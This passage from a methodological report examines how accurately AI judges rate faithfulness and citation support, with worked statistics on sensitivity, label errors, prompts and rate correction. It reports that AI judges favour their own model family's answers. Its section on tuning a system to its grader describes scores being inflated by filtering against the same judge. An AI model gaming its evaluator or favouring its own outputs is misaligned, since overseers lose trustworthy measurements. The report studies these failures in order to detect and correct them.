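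GPT-4o's ratings matched the assessors' on 56% of the 6,742 pairs that the assessors rated from scratch. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs, and GPT-4o chose it for 18%. If the assessors' labels are treated as correct, GPT-4o recognised only about 40% of the pairs with no support and rated most of the rest "partial support". If partial support also counts as a failure, GPT-4o's sensitivity rises to 73%, with a specificity of 74%.

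The human ratings may be less reliable than GPT-4o's, though. An independent rater reassessed 537 pairs on which an assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. For the pairs rated from scratch, this rater agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o typically erred by rating a passage as partial support when it shared a sentence's theme but confirmed nothing in it. Because only one person did the reassessment, the result gives reason to doubt the human ratings but doesn't prove that GPT-4o was more accurate overall.

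In a second set of 4,165 pairs, assessors saw GPT-4o's rating before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The rating may have helped them notice text they would have missed, or they may have deferred to it.

GPT-4o was much better at ranking systems than at rating single sentences. Its ranking of the 45 systems correlated with the assessors' ranking at a Kendall's τ above 0.79, so the two agreed on the order of roughly nine in ten pairs of systems. Many errors on individual sentences cancel out when ratings are averaged, provided they affect all systems about equally.

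Newer judges did better in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026), which examined 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed to YouTube videos. Three AI judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description, and two people each labelled a separate sample of about 100 claims.

One annotator labelled 46 claims as unsupported and 55 as supported. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46, GPT-5.2 missed one, and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. Each judge wrongly flagged three to five of the supported claims. The judges agreed less often with the other annotator. Gemini matched 90% of that annotator's labels, GPT-5.2 matched 82%, and Grok, which missed 14 unsupported claims, matched 80%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to the model applying a stricter standard to overstatement.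 The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so we shouldn't expect a judge to agree with each of them much more often than that.

Gemini's record of zero misses in 46 is impressive, but with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 92% to 100%. The researchers also balanced both samples on Gemini's own verdicts, which probably makes its sensitivity look higher than it is.

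### When a strong model makes the errors

A judge that performs well on one model's answers may fail on another's. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, using the task of turning a few structured facts, such as a footballer's name and club, into sentences. They compared T5-large, an older model fine-tuned for the task, with Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent model with 550 billion parameters. An annotator checked both models' texts for the same 110 sets of facts. The judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, answered three yes-or-no questions about each text with reasoning switched off.

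| System | Judge | Faulty texts caught | False alarms | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | DeepSeek | 11 of 14 | 10 | 88% | 0.56 |
| T5-large | GLM | 11 of 14 | 3 | 95% | 0.75 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | DeepSeek | 1 of 9 | 5 | 88% | 0.07 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | GLM | 0 of 9 | 2 | 90% | −0.03 |

DeepSeek agreed with people on 97 of 110 texts each for T5 and Nemotron, but its κ was 0.56 for T5 and 0.07 for Nemotron, a difference that accuracy alone does not show.

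Rare errors lower κ, so Nemotron's lower error rate might seem to explain why the judges failed on it. The table below applies the formulas to an imaginary judge with a fixed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, and changes only how common unsupported answers are.

| Unsupported answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | κ | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 85% | 0.69 | 77% |
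| 10% | 89% | 85% | 0.53 | 47% |
| 3% | 90% | 85% | 0.28 | 20% |

The judge is equally good in every row. But when only 3% of answers are unsupported, four of every five flags are false alarms, because the judge has many more supported answers to flag by mistake.

But people found faults in 14 of T5's texts and nine of Nemotron's, not a large difference. If DeepSeek had been as sensitive and specific on Nemotron's texts as on T5's, its κ would have fallen only to about 0.47. It fell much further mainly because the two models made different kinds of error. T5 reversed relations and garbled names, and the judges caught all or most of these ten failures. All nine of Nemotron's faults were unsupported elaborations, meaning plausible additions that the facts didn't contain. T5 had three of these as well, and the judges caught one of the 12.

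This distorts the comparison between the systems. The annotator found about one and a half times as many faulty texts from T5 as from Nemotron, a difference small enough to be chance. DeepSeek flagged 21 of T5's texts and six of Nemotron's, and GLM flagged 14 and two, so both made Nemotron look far more faithful than T5. The formula for J assumed that a judge is equally skilled on both models' texts, which is far from true here. As models stop contradicting their sources and err mainly by adding unsupported claims, an unchanged judge could overstate the improvement.

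The counts are small, so neither sensitivity is precise. The 95% interval runs up to about 34% for GLM's result of none in nine, and from about 49% to 95% for 11 in 14. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the systems is probably real. One person did the original labelling, and a second settled disputes after reading the judges' explanations, which may have biased the decisions in the judges' favour. The counts also omit any error that the annotators and judges all missed, so Priyanka and colleagues treat the judges' sensitivity as an upper bound.

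When errors are rare, annotators must read many answers to measure a judge's accuracy precisely. To test a judge on 50 unsupported answers from a model with a rate of 3%, they would have to read about 1,700 answers. Evaluators can reduce this work by choosing answers likely to contain errors, as FaithBench and TRIVIA+ did, but the judge's scores then apply to those selected answers and not to the model's ordinary output.

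### Why the results differ so much

The table puts the main results on the same scale. Some of the figures are calculated from published counts or scores.

| Test | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video claims, sample with 46 unsupported | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| Texts by T5-large | GLM-5.3-Flash | 79% | 97% | 88% |
| FaithBench, with annotated examples | o3-mini | 81% | 87% | 84% |
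| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| TREC, full support required | GPT-4o | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| FaithBench, without examples | o3-mini | – | – | 69% |
| Texts by Nemotron-3-Ultra | GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 98% | 49% |

Differences in difficulty explain much of the spread in scores. With the same prompt, o3-mini scored 83% on ordinary RAGTruth summaries and 63% on the disputed cases selected for FaithBench, so case selection can lower a judge's score by 20 points. Results also vary by task within RAGTruth. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that runs on a group's own computers, tested a small MiniCheck model on 120 RAGTruth responses. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, was 0.95 for question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 for the other two tasks. The developers therefore consider the check valid only for question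 answering, the task they use it for.

How often errors occur affects accuracy, precision, F1 and κ, but it doesn't by itself change balanced accuracy, so it can't explain the bottom row of the table. A more plausible explanation is that additions are harder to detect than contradictions, because the judge has to notice that something is absent from the source rather than find a line that conflicts with the claim. Yet most of the video claims that Gemini and Grok rejected contained details that the video's text didn't mention. An exact date or an unmentioned name may be easier to spot than a vaguer embellishment. On the full set of texts, Priyanka and colleagues' judges also caught some additions of one kind, in which a text rewords a relation to mean more than the facts give, such as "plays for" when the facts give only a club.

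AI judges perform worse on long sources, but they can also perform poorly on short ones. Each text in the Nemotron test described at most seven facts.

The effect of newer judges is the hardest to isolate, because studies of recent and older judges used different material. The clearest evidence is the FACTS Grounding comparison described earlier, in which newer judges scored higher than older ones on the same answers, although the prompt had also changed. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), faithfulness scores from GPT-5.1 correlated with human scores at 0.83 on 50 examples. This correlation is strong, but it compares graded scores and doesn't measure how many unsupported claims the judge missed.

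Newer models aren't necessarily accurate judges either. GPT-5 missed seven of eight bad outputs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly caught, and the two judges that missed Nemotron's elaborations were both 2026 models, though small and fast ones. The most accurate judge may also cost too much to use. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) compared DeepSeek, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with human faithfulness labels. Opus 5 agreed most with the human labels, but it would have been too expensive to run on the full dataset.

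Researchers could measure how much judges have improved by running the strongest current models on FaithBench and on the long sources in TRIVIA+, using the older judges' prompts. They would need to report sensitivity separately for contradictions and additions, since a judge can detect contradictions very well while missing nearly all additions.

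## Why does the measured rate change with the judge?

Judges differ widely in how much support they count as enough. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier.

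Four open-weight models wrote the answers. Each model used the prompts of two published research assistants, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and a plain setup. The plain answers had slightly lower rates under every verifier, so differences between the answers explain part of the range. On the same answers, the strictest verifier's rate was still three to six times the most lenient one's.

Goo and colleagues also tested the verifiers on SciFact, a human-labeled dataset of scientific claims and passages. They treat "supported" as the positive class, so their "recall" is this table's specificity, and their "specificity" is this table's sensitivity.

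| Verifier | Good citations passed (specificity) | Bad citations flagged (sensitivity) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 72% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 69% |
| Ragas | 30% | 96% | 63% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 61% |

AttrScore and DeBERTa are small trained classifiers. DeBERTa has the lowest balanced accuracy, but it is about as good as AttrScore at ranking good citations above bad ones (AUROC 0.90 versus 0.88). The two differ mainly in the score at which they start counting a citation as good.

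The strict verifiers' higher rates came mostly from rejecting good citations. In a sample of 300 citations from the AI answers, AttrScore flagged 13 and DeBERTa flagged 53. If AttrScore detects 54% of bad citations, as it did on SciFact, the sample contains at most about 24 bad ones, even if all 13 flags were correct. At least 29 of the citations DeBERTa flagged must then be good. This is an estimate, because nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand and AttrScore's sensitivity may differ on them.

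The verifiers also disagreed about which citations were bad. Negative-specific agreement measures how far two verifiers flag the same items:

negative-specific agreement = 2 × items both flag ÷ (items A flags + items B flags)

It is 1 if they flag exactly the same items and 0 if they share no flags. The counts below follow from the published agreement figures. The last column gives the agreement if the stricter verifier had also flagged every citation that the more lenient one flagged.

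| Pair (citations flagged) | Flagged by both | Agreement | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore (13), GPT-4o (20) | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| AttrScore (13), DeBERTa (53) | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o (20), DeBERTa (53) | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The same measure for citations that both verifiers passed was 0.90 to 0.96, partly because every verifier passed most citations. A difference in strictness explains much of the disagreement between AttrScore and DeBERTa, since DeBERTa also flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged. It explains much less of the disagreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers of citations but only five of the same ones. Because these two flagged so few citations, the 95% interval for their agreement on flagged citations is wide, from 0.08 to 0.50.

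### A gap between two models that disappeared

Mohammadi's pilot on partly covered questions suggests that a new judge can change the ranking of models by being stricter on some than on others. Each question had three parts, and the supplied material covered some or all of them. A judge checked whether the model used only the material to answer the covered parts and made no claims about the rest.

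Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers right on 54% of parts and Llama 3.1 8B's right on 44%. The 95% interval for the difference was 1 to 19 percentage points in Haiku's favour. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the scores were 30% for Haiku and 32% for Llama, and the 95% interval ran from 11 points in Llama's favour to 8 in Haiku's.

This is a very small study. One person wrote all 30 cases and labelled the samples used to check the judges. It compares only two models, and both judges come from Anthropic. The first interval barely excludes zero, so the original gap may be due to chance.

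Mohammadi also ran Ragas on 20 hand-labelled answers. It scored all of them below perfect, including the five Mohammadi judged clean, and no lower cut-off separated the clean answers from the flawed ones. Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Because it penalises honest abstentions, it is unsuitable when abstaining is the right response.

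### Partial support and the wording of the prompt

Judges' instructions differ most on claims that a source partly supports. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote medical guidelines, uses a strict prompt. The judge may use only the quotation as evidence, and one contradicted point makes the whole claim "contradicted". If the judge can't choose between two verdicts, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit. *FaithLens* (2025), a paper on detecting unfaithful claims, uses a looser prompt that lets a claim pass if the document "strongly" implies it.

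In one of Mohammadi's examples, the source states that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, and the answer states that the score needed is 6.5. A strict judge should call this an overstatement, while a judge with the looser prompt could reasonably pass it. Mohammadi found that both the judges and the human labeller had the most trouble with answers that slightly overstated the source. Among Jeong's biomedical citations, counting partial support as a failure roughly quadrupled the failure rate.

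Even with the same verifier, a different prompt can produce a different rate. Goo and colleagues tried two prompts with AttrScore on 802 labelled pairs. With the first, it passed 94% of good citations and caught 48% of bad ones. With the second, it passed 87% and caught 72%. If 10% of a system's citations were bad, the measured rate would be about 10% with the first prompt and 19% with the second. The first figure would be close to the true rate only because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

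Testing prompts on a small sample can also lead to the wrong choice. The first prompt had the higher κ on 208 pairs (0.46 against 0.33), but the second had the higher κ on the 802 (0.57 against 0.38). *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, which tests how faithfully models turn structured facts into sentences, had a similar problem with a judge prompt refined using DeepSeek V4 Pro and 540 human-labelled texts. DeepSeek's weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, fell from 0.56 on those texts to 0.35 on 108 new ones. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 scored 0.71 on both.

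### When the judge relies on its own knowledge

A judge may pass an unsupported claim because it matches what the judge learned in training, or reject a faithful one because the source contradicts that training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*, using reference answers instead of source passages. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and had 13 models grade answers against it. In one example, they changed the reference from the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, so an answer naming Lehmann should pass even if the judge learned in training that Buffon is correct.

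The largest drops came on science questions where the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Plausible replacements lowered scores less, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on the same questions. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the new reference. Scores hardly fell when the replacement was an answer the judge believed, so the conflict with the judge's knowledge probably caused the drop. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and more detailed instructions did not fix the problem.

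GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, so this may be a minor problem for the best current judges. The effect may also be weaker when the judge reads a whole passage, which gives more context than a wrong name alone.

The study of structured facts is closer to a faithfulness test. Some of its facts were true, and others had names, places or dates swapped. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi K3 rated texts about swapped facts 0.05 points lower than texts about true ones. DeepSeek's ratings of the same texts showed a gap of 0.18 points, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that models resist facts they disbelieve.

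Even the small gap Kimi measured between texts about true facts and texts about swapped facts may come from Kimi's own scoring. In the sample that people also rated, Kimi scored texts about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but texts about swapped facts only 0.16 points higher. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the gap Kimi measured.

### Leniency and preference for one's own family

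Some judges rarely criticise anything. When nine models from 2023 and 2024 rated one another's answers for *Play Favorites*, most of the average scores were between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.0. In Mohammadi's pilot, Haiku found added claims in 25% of the covered parts of its own answers, while Sonnet found them in 56% of the same parts. For Llama's answers, Haiku's figure was 26% and Sonnet's was 41%.

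Haiku was therefore more lenient than Sonnet towards both models' answers, especially its own. This could be self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own answers too highly. It could also mean that Haiku's additions are harder to notice, because the two models write differently.

A high score for a judge's own answers isn't enough to prove self-preference, since those answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* therefore compares the judge's scores with those of trained human raters. In simplified form, its model is:

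judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the same family)

The baseline allows for a judge that scores every model's answers generously, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the baseline is zero. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge will give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer.

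Three people rated each of 5,364 answers on six qualities, including faithfulness. After allowing for those ratings, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. These estimates pool all six qualities, so they don't measure how much self-preference lowers a fabrication rate. But they show that self-preference varies too much between judges for one correction to work for all of them.

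### Long sources

How software feeds a long passage to a verifier can change the measured rate more than the choice of verifier does. Goo and colleagues warn that giving the verifier only the beginning of each passage raises the rate severalfold, because the supporting sentence may come later. An earlier version of their comparison cut the passages short for GPT-4o but not for the other verifiers, an error they then corrected.

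The two classifiers checked each passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters, and a claim counted as supported if any window supported it. This avoids missing evidence near the end of a passage, but it gives a bad citation more chances to pass. A 3,000-character passage has nine windows, and a 15,000-character one has 49. If each window had an independent 2% chance of wrongly supporting a claim, a bad citation would pass 17% of the time with the shorter passage and 63% with the longer one. Real windows aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Windows can also cause false alarms, because a claim that combines two distant sentences may not be fully supported by any single window.

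### Explanations written to fit a verdict

Evaluators often read a judge's explanations to decide whether to trust its verdicts or how to improve its prompt. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested whether those explanations depend on the text in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). They had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of the same content. They then labeled one summary as coming from a language model and the other as coming from an older method, and sometimes swapped the labels.

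The models first judged the summaries with swapped labels, then saw the correct labels and could revise their verdicts. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had not changed. Even when a verdict stayed the same, the explanation sometimes shifted towards the label. This happened in about 43% of cases for Mistral 7B and in 10% or fewer for three of the other models.

The revisions fell to 5–22% when the judge first wrote notes with supporting quotations and then scored using only those notes. A list of criteria without this step didn't help, and it made the judges more likely to favour a summary padded with redundant text. A persuasive explanation is therefore still weak evidence that a verdict is right, although stronger judges may behave better than these five, which all have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The study gives no confidence intervals.

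### Mistakes in the gold labels

Some of the human labels used to test judges are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, after removing statements too vague to check. They ran four language models on the claims and looked for cases where a model disagreed with the human label. Three AI judges then checked the model's reasoning in those cases, and people reviewed the 344 where all three found it sound.

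The model was wrong in only 68 of these cases. The original label was wrong in 117, and the right answer was debatable in the other 159. One debatable case depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" and "United" can mean the same football club. The reviewers, all authors of the paper, agreed with each other only 52.4% of the time at first.

Of the 1,749 claims, 6.7% had wrong labels and 9.1% had debatable ones. A perfect judge would disagree with every wrong label. If it also matched half of the debatable labels, it would score about 89% accuracy against the dataset labels. A judge that scored much higher would probably have learned the datasets' mistakes or conventions. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their error rates to the full datasets. They also reviewed only cases where a model had disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four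 models agreed with.

Label errors distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and annotators mislabel 2% of the supported claims and 2% of the unsupported ones. They will correctly mark about 29 claims as unsupported and wrongly mark about 19 others. A perfect judge will flag only about 29 of those 48 claims, so its measured sensitivity will be about 60%.

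Correcting the labels can also change how judges rank. MiniCheck, the small trained classifier, ranked second of nine judges on the original labels but fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected the errors and removed the debatable claims. On the debatable claims alone, it ranked first, and the small Llama 3.1 8B beat OpenAI's much stronger o1. Scores on these claims may mostly measure how well a judge matches each dataset's conventions. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some wrong annotations in FaithBench, which may explain part of the gap between their best judge and a perfect score.

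### Tuning a system to the judge that grades it

If developers use the same judge to improve a system and to grade it, the judge's mistakes stop showing up in the results. Suppose a system writes 1,000 sentences, 100 of them unsupported, and deletes every sentence that the judge flags. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity will remove 80 unsupported sentences and 90 supported ones. The true rate will fall from 10% to 2.4%, but the rate measured with the same judge will be 0%. If the judge's sensitivity were only 40%, the true rate would be 6.9% and the measured rate would still be 0%.

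Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tried this with Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations. The judge, AutoARGUE, checks whether each citation supports its sentence and whether the report covers a list of key facts that people prepared. When Crucible filtered its sentences with AutoARGUE's citation prompt, its citation score rose by 18–20%. When it also had the list, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. Dietz and colleagues don't consider these scores a real achievement.

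They later entered versions of the system in the TREC 2025 search evaluations. In a track with automatic grading, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's versions scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the judge may not account for the whole gap, but people gave different scores to versions that looked equally good under automatic grading.

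This can occur without cheating, since a developer might happen to use the same model as the evaluator or a similar prompt. Dietz and colleagues recommend testing systems on platforms that keep the evaluation material hidden. Grading a sample of the final answers with people, or with a judge not used in development, would also expose errors that the original judge misses.

### Would a panel of judges solve the problem?

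A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent, a majority vote has a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 97%. Using judges from different developers, as FACTS does, can also reduce the effect of self-preference.

But a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Combining the two judges that missed Nemotron's elaborations would have barely helped, and the majority vote in Tamber and colleagues' test did no better than o3-mini alone.

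A panel also has to decide how many votes it takes to flag a citation, which brings back the problem of where to draw the line. The overlaps among AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa limit what each rule could report for Goo and colleagues' 300 citations:

| Rule for flagging a citation | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|
| All three verifiers flag it | 0.3–1.7% |
| At least two flag it | 5.0–7.7% |
| At least one flags it | 20.7–22.0% |

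The choice of rule for combining the verifiers' votes changes the rate by a factor of at least 12, a wider spread than among the three verifiers on their own. The votes give no evidence that the majority rate is the closest to the truth. Goo and colleagues reject panels for this reason and use human labels to set the cut-off for a single verifier. A panel is more useful for finding doubtful cases. Seo and colleagues used disagreements between models and labels to narrow their human review to a fifth of the claims.

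## How can a judge be tested, and a rate corrected for its errors?

A judge's accuracy varies so much from one task to the next that an evaluator can't tell from its published score how often it will be wrong on a particular system's answers. To find out, the evaluator has to have people label some of those answers. The same labels can help correct the fabrication rate.

### A procedure for testing a judge

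1. *Write the rubric and choose the unit.* The people and the judge should follow the same rules on partial support, arithmetic, true additions and refusals. Otherwise some of their disagreements will be about the rules. The evaluator also has to decide whether a verdict applies to a claim or a whole answer.

2. *Draw a random sample from the answers the judge will really score.* If about 5% of a system's answers are unsupported, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them. A comparison between two models needs a sample from each.

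3. *Have two people label every answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict.* In the TREC comparison described earlier, assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its rating first. A third person can settle disagreements, and the evaluator should report how common they were.

4. *Fix the judge's model and prompt before running it on the sample.* An evaluator who revises the prompt after seeing the judge's mistakes needs a new sample, because the revised prompt may fit only the old one.

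5. *Add planted errors of known types.* These show which kinds of error the judge misses.

6. *Report sensitivity and specificity separately, with intervals.* Suppose the judge flags 40 of the 50 unsupported answers and passes 855 of the 950 supported ones. Its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, and its specificity is 90%, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. The first interval is much wider because it is based on only 50 answers. Results for planted errors should stay out of both figures.

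### What planted errors miss

The evaluator plants an error by changing one thing in a claim that both people marked as supported. The examples below use the invented migraine trial from the start of the report.

| Type of error | Supported claim | Altered claim |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | The trial enrolled 40 adults. | The trial enrolled 60 adults. |
| Swapped group | Eight placebo patients reported fewer headaches. | Eight patients on the drug reported fewer headaches. |
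| Dropped hedge | The drug may have helped some patients. | The drug helped some patients. |
| Overgeneralisation | More patients improved on the drug than on the placebo. | The drug works for most people with migraine. |
| Added detail | Patients took the drug for 12 weeks. | Patients took the drug for 12 weeks, one tablet each morning. |

Someone should check every altered claim, because a change can accidentally leave a claim that the source still supports.

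Planting errors takes much less work than searching for real ones. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024), a paper on scoring faithfulness, used planted errors because real ones were too scarce in the applications it studied, although it says real errors are more valuable.

The main weakness is that the evaluator chooses the mix of errors. If a judge catches 95% of changed numbers and 40% of added details, it catches 67.5% of errors in an equal mix. If four-fifths of the system's real errors are added details and the rest are changed numbers, the judge catches only 51% of them.

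Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real errors of the same type. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. It also describes a middle group of errors that the model makes itself under conditions chosen to provoke them, such as when the tester withholds the document it needs. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark for machine translation, compared detectors on ordinary translations and on translations by a deliberately disturbed model, and concluded that results from the disturbed model were likely not to transfer. The Mistral detector described earlier also did far better on planted errors than on natural ones.

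*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of peer reviews, provides some evidence on the other side. It trained a detector only on planted errors and ran it on 1,161 real reviews of conference papers. The detector found all 20 hallucinations that human annotators had identified, but it also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250, so only around 7% of its flags were correct. An evaluator can use planted errors to find a judge's weak points, but the sensitivity used to correct a rate should be measured on natural errors.

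### Sampling from the judge's own flags

When errors are rare, most of a random sample will be supported answers, and people will spend most of their time reading those. To save time, an evaluator might take half the sample from the answers the judge flagged and half from those it passed. Unless the evaluator corrects for this split, it makes the judge's sensitivity look much too high, as probably happened with Gemini in the study of video claims.

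Suppose a system has written 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are unsupported. The judge flags 600 of these and also flags 400 of the 9,000 supported answers, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 95.6%. The evaluator draws 200 answers at random from the 1,000 flagged ones and 200 from the 9,000 passed ones. On average, people will find:

| | Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged answers | 120 | 80 |
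| 200 passed answers | 9 | 191 |

The judge flagged 120 of the 129 unsupported answers in this sample, an apparent sensitivity of 93%. It passed 191 of the 271 supported ones, an apparent specificity of 70%. Both figures are wrong because the sample contains one in 5 of the answers the judge flagged but only one in 45 of those it passed, which include all the unsupported answers it failed to flag.

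To fix this, the evaluator weights each sampled answer by the number of answers it represents, which is 5 for a flagged answer and 45 for a passed one. The weighted count of unsupported answers is 120 × 5 = 600 flagged and 9 × 45 = 405 passed, so the sensitivity is 600 / 1,005 = 59.7%. The same weights give a specificity of 95.6%.

Reweighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the estimate of the judge's misses is based on only nine answers. Another sample could easily contain four or 15, which would put the sensitivity at about 77% or 47%. Drawing a larger share of the sample from the answers the judge passed would narrow that range.

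### Stress tests

A judge can also be right about an answer for fragile reasons. The Judge Reliability Harness, a free software library from the research organisation RAND, tests for this by altering answers and checking whether the judge responds as it should. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe several kinds of test:

- Label flip: a language model rewrites a good answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric. The judge should change its verdict.
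- Formatting: the software adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. The verdict should stay the same.
- Paraphrase and length: a model rewords, expands or shortens the answer without changing its content. Again, the verdict should stay the same.
- Repetition: the judge scores identical copies of an answer, to see whether its verdicts vary by chance.

People can accept, edit or reject each altered item before it goes to the judge. This review matters most for complicated material. When the software planted violations in 16 records of AI agents at work, reviewers had to edit 14 of them.

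Dev and colleagues used the harness to test four judges on four benchmarks. Three concern harmful requests and the fourth student essays, so none tests faithfulness to sources. No judge did well on everything. On one of the safety benchmarks, the judges gave the right verdict on flipped answers only 50% of the time on average. On the agent records, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of 16 planted violations and GPT-4o missed two.

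They conclude that changes in formatting usually disrupt judges more than changes in wording, but the evidence for this is weak. The harness scores a judge by how often it matches the expected label, so a judge that was already wrong about the original answer fails the formatting test too. On the essays, judges matched the expected grade for 37.5% of unaltered copies and for 35% to 52.5% of reformatted ones, so formatting may have had little to do with the failures. Most tests also used only about ten items, and a score of five out of ten has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 76%.

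The method is easy to adapt to retrieved sources. An evaluator could reformat an answer, reorder the passages or add an irrelevant citation, then count how often the verdict changes. Comparing verdicts this way would avoid the problem with the harness's scores.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use simple algebra to correct the fabrication rate. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

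The judge flags answers for two reasons. It correctly flags a share of the unsupported answers equal to its sensitivity, and it wrongly flags a share of the supported ones equal to 1 − specificity. The total is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

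Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, the measure of a judge's quality introduced earlier.

Tamber and colleagues' counts for FaithJudge, the judge that sees annotated examples, can serve as an illustration. It flagged 322 of 396 unsupported summaries and passed 176 of 203 supported ones, so its sensitivity is 0.813, its specificity is 0.867 and J is 0.680. If it flagged 20% of a system's answers, the corrected rate would be:

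(0.200 + 0.867 − 1) ÷ 0.680 = 0.067 ÷ 0.680 ≈ 10%

So about 60% of the flags would be false alarms. Other flagged rates give the following results:

| Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | −5% |
| 13.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 54% |

A judge with this specificity would flag 13.3% of answers even if all of them were supported, so a flagged rate of about 13% corrects to zero. Evaluators usually report a negative corrected rate as zero too, but a clearly negative one suggests that the judge's specificity is higher on the new answers than it was in the test. At high rates, missed errors outnumber false alarms, so the correction raises the rate. For FaithJudge, the two cancel out at a true rate of about 42%.

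These values only illustrate the calculation. They come from FaithBench's unusually hard cases, and the judge's specificity on ordinary summaries is probably higher. They also leave out the summaries labelled Benign or Questionable. If Questionable summaries count as unsupported and Benign ones as supported, FaithJudge's sensitivity falls to 78% and its specificity to 79%. Correcting a flagged rate of 20% would then give a result slightly below zero instead of 10%.

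The corrected rate can also be badly wrong if the sensitivity and specificity come from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers that was never reweighted. In the example with 10,000 answers, the judge flags 10% and the true rate is 10%. Correcting with the reweighted values gives 10%, but the unweighted values give about −31%.

### How certain is the corrected rate?

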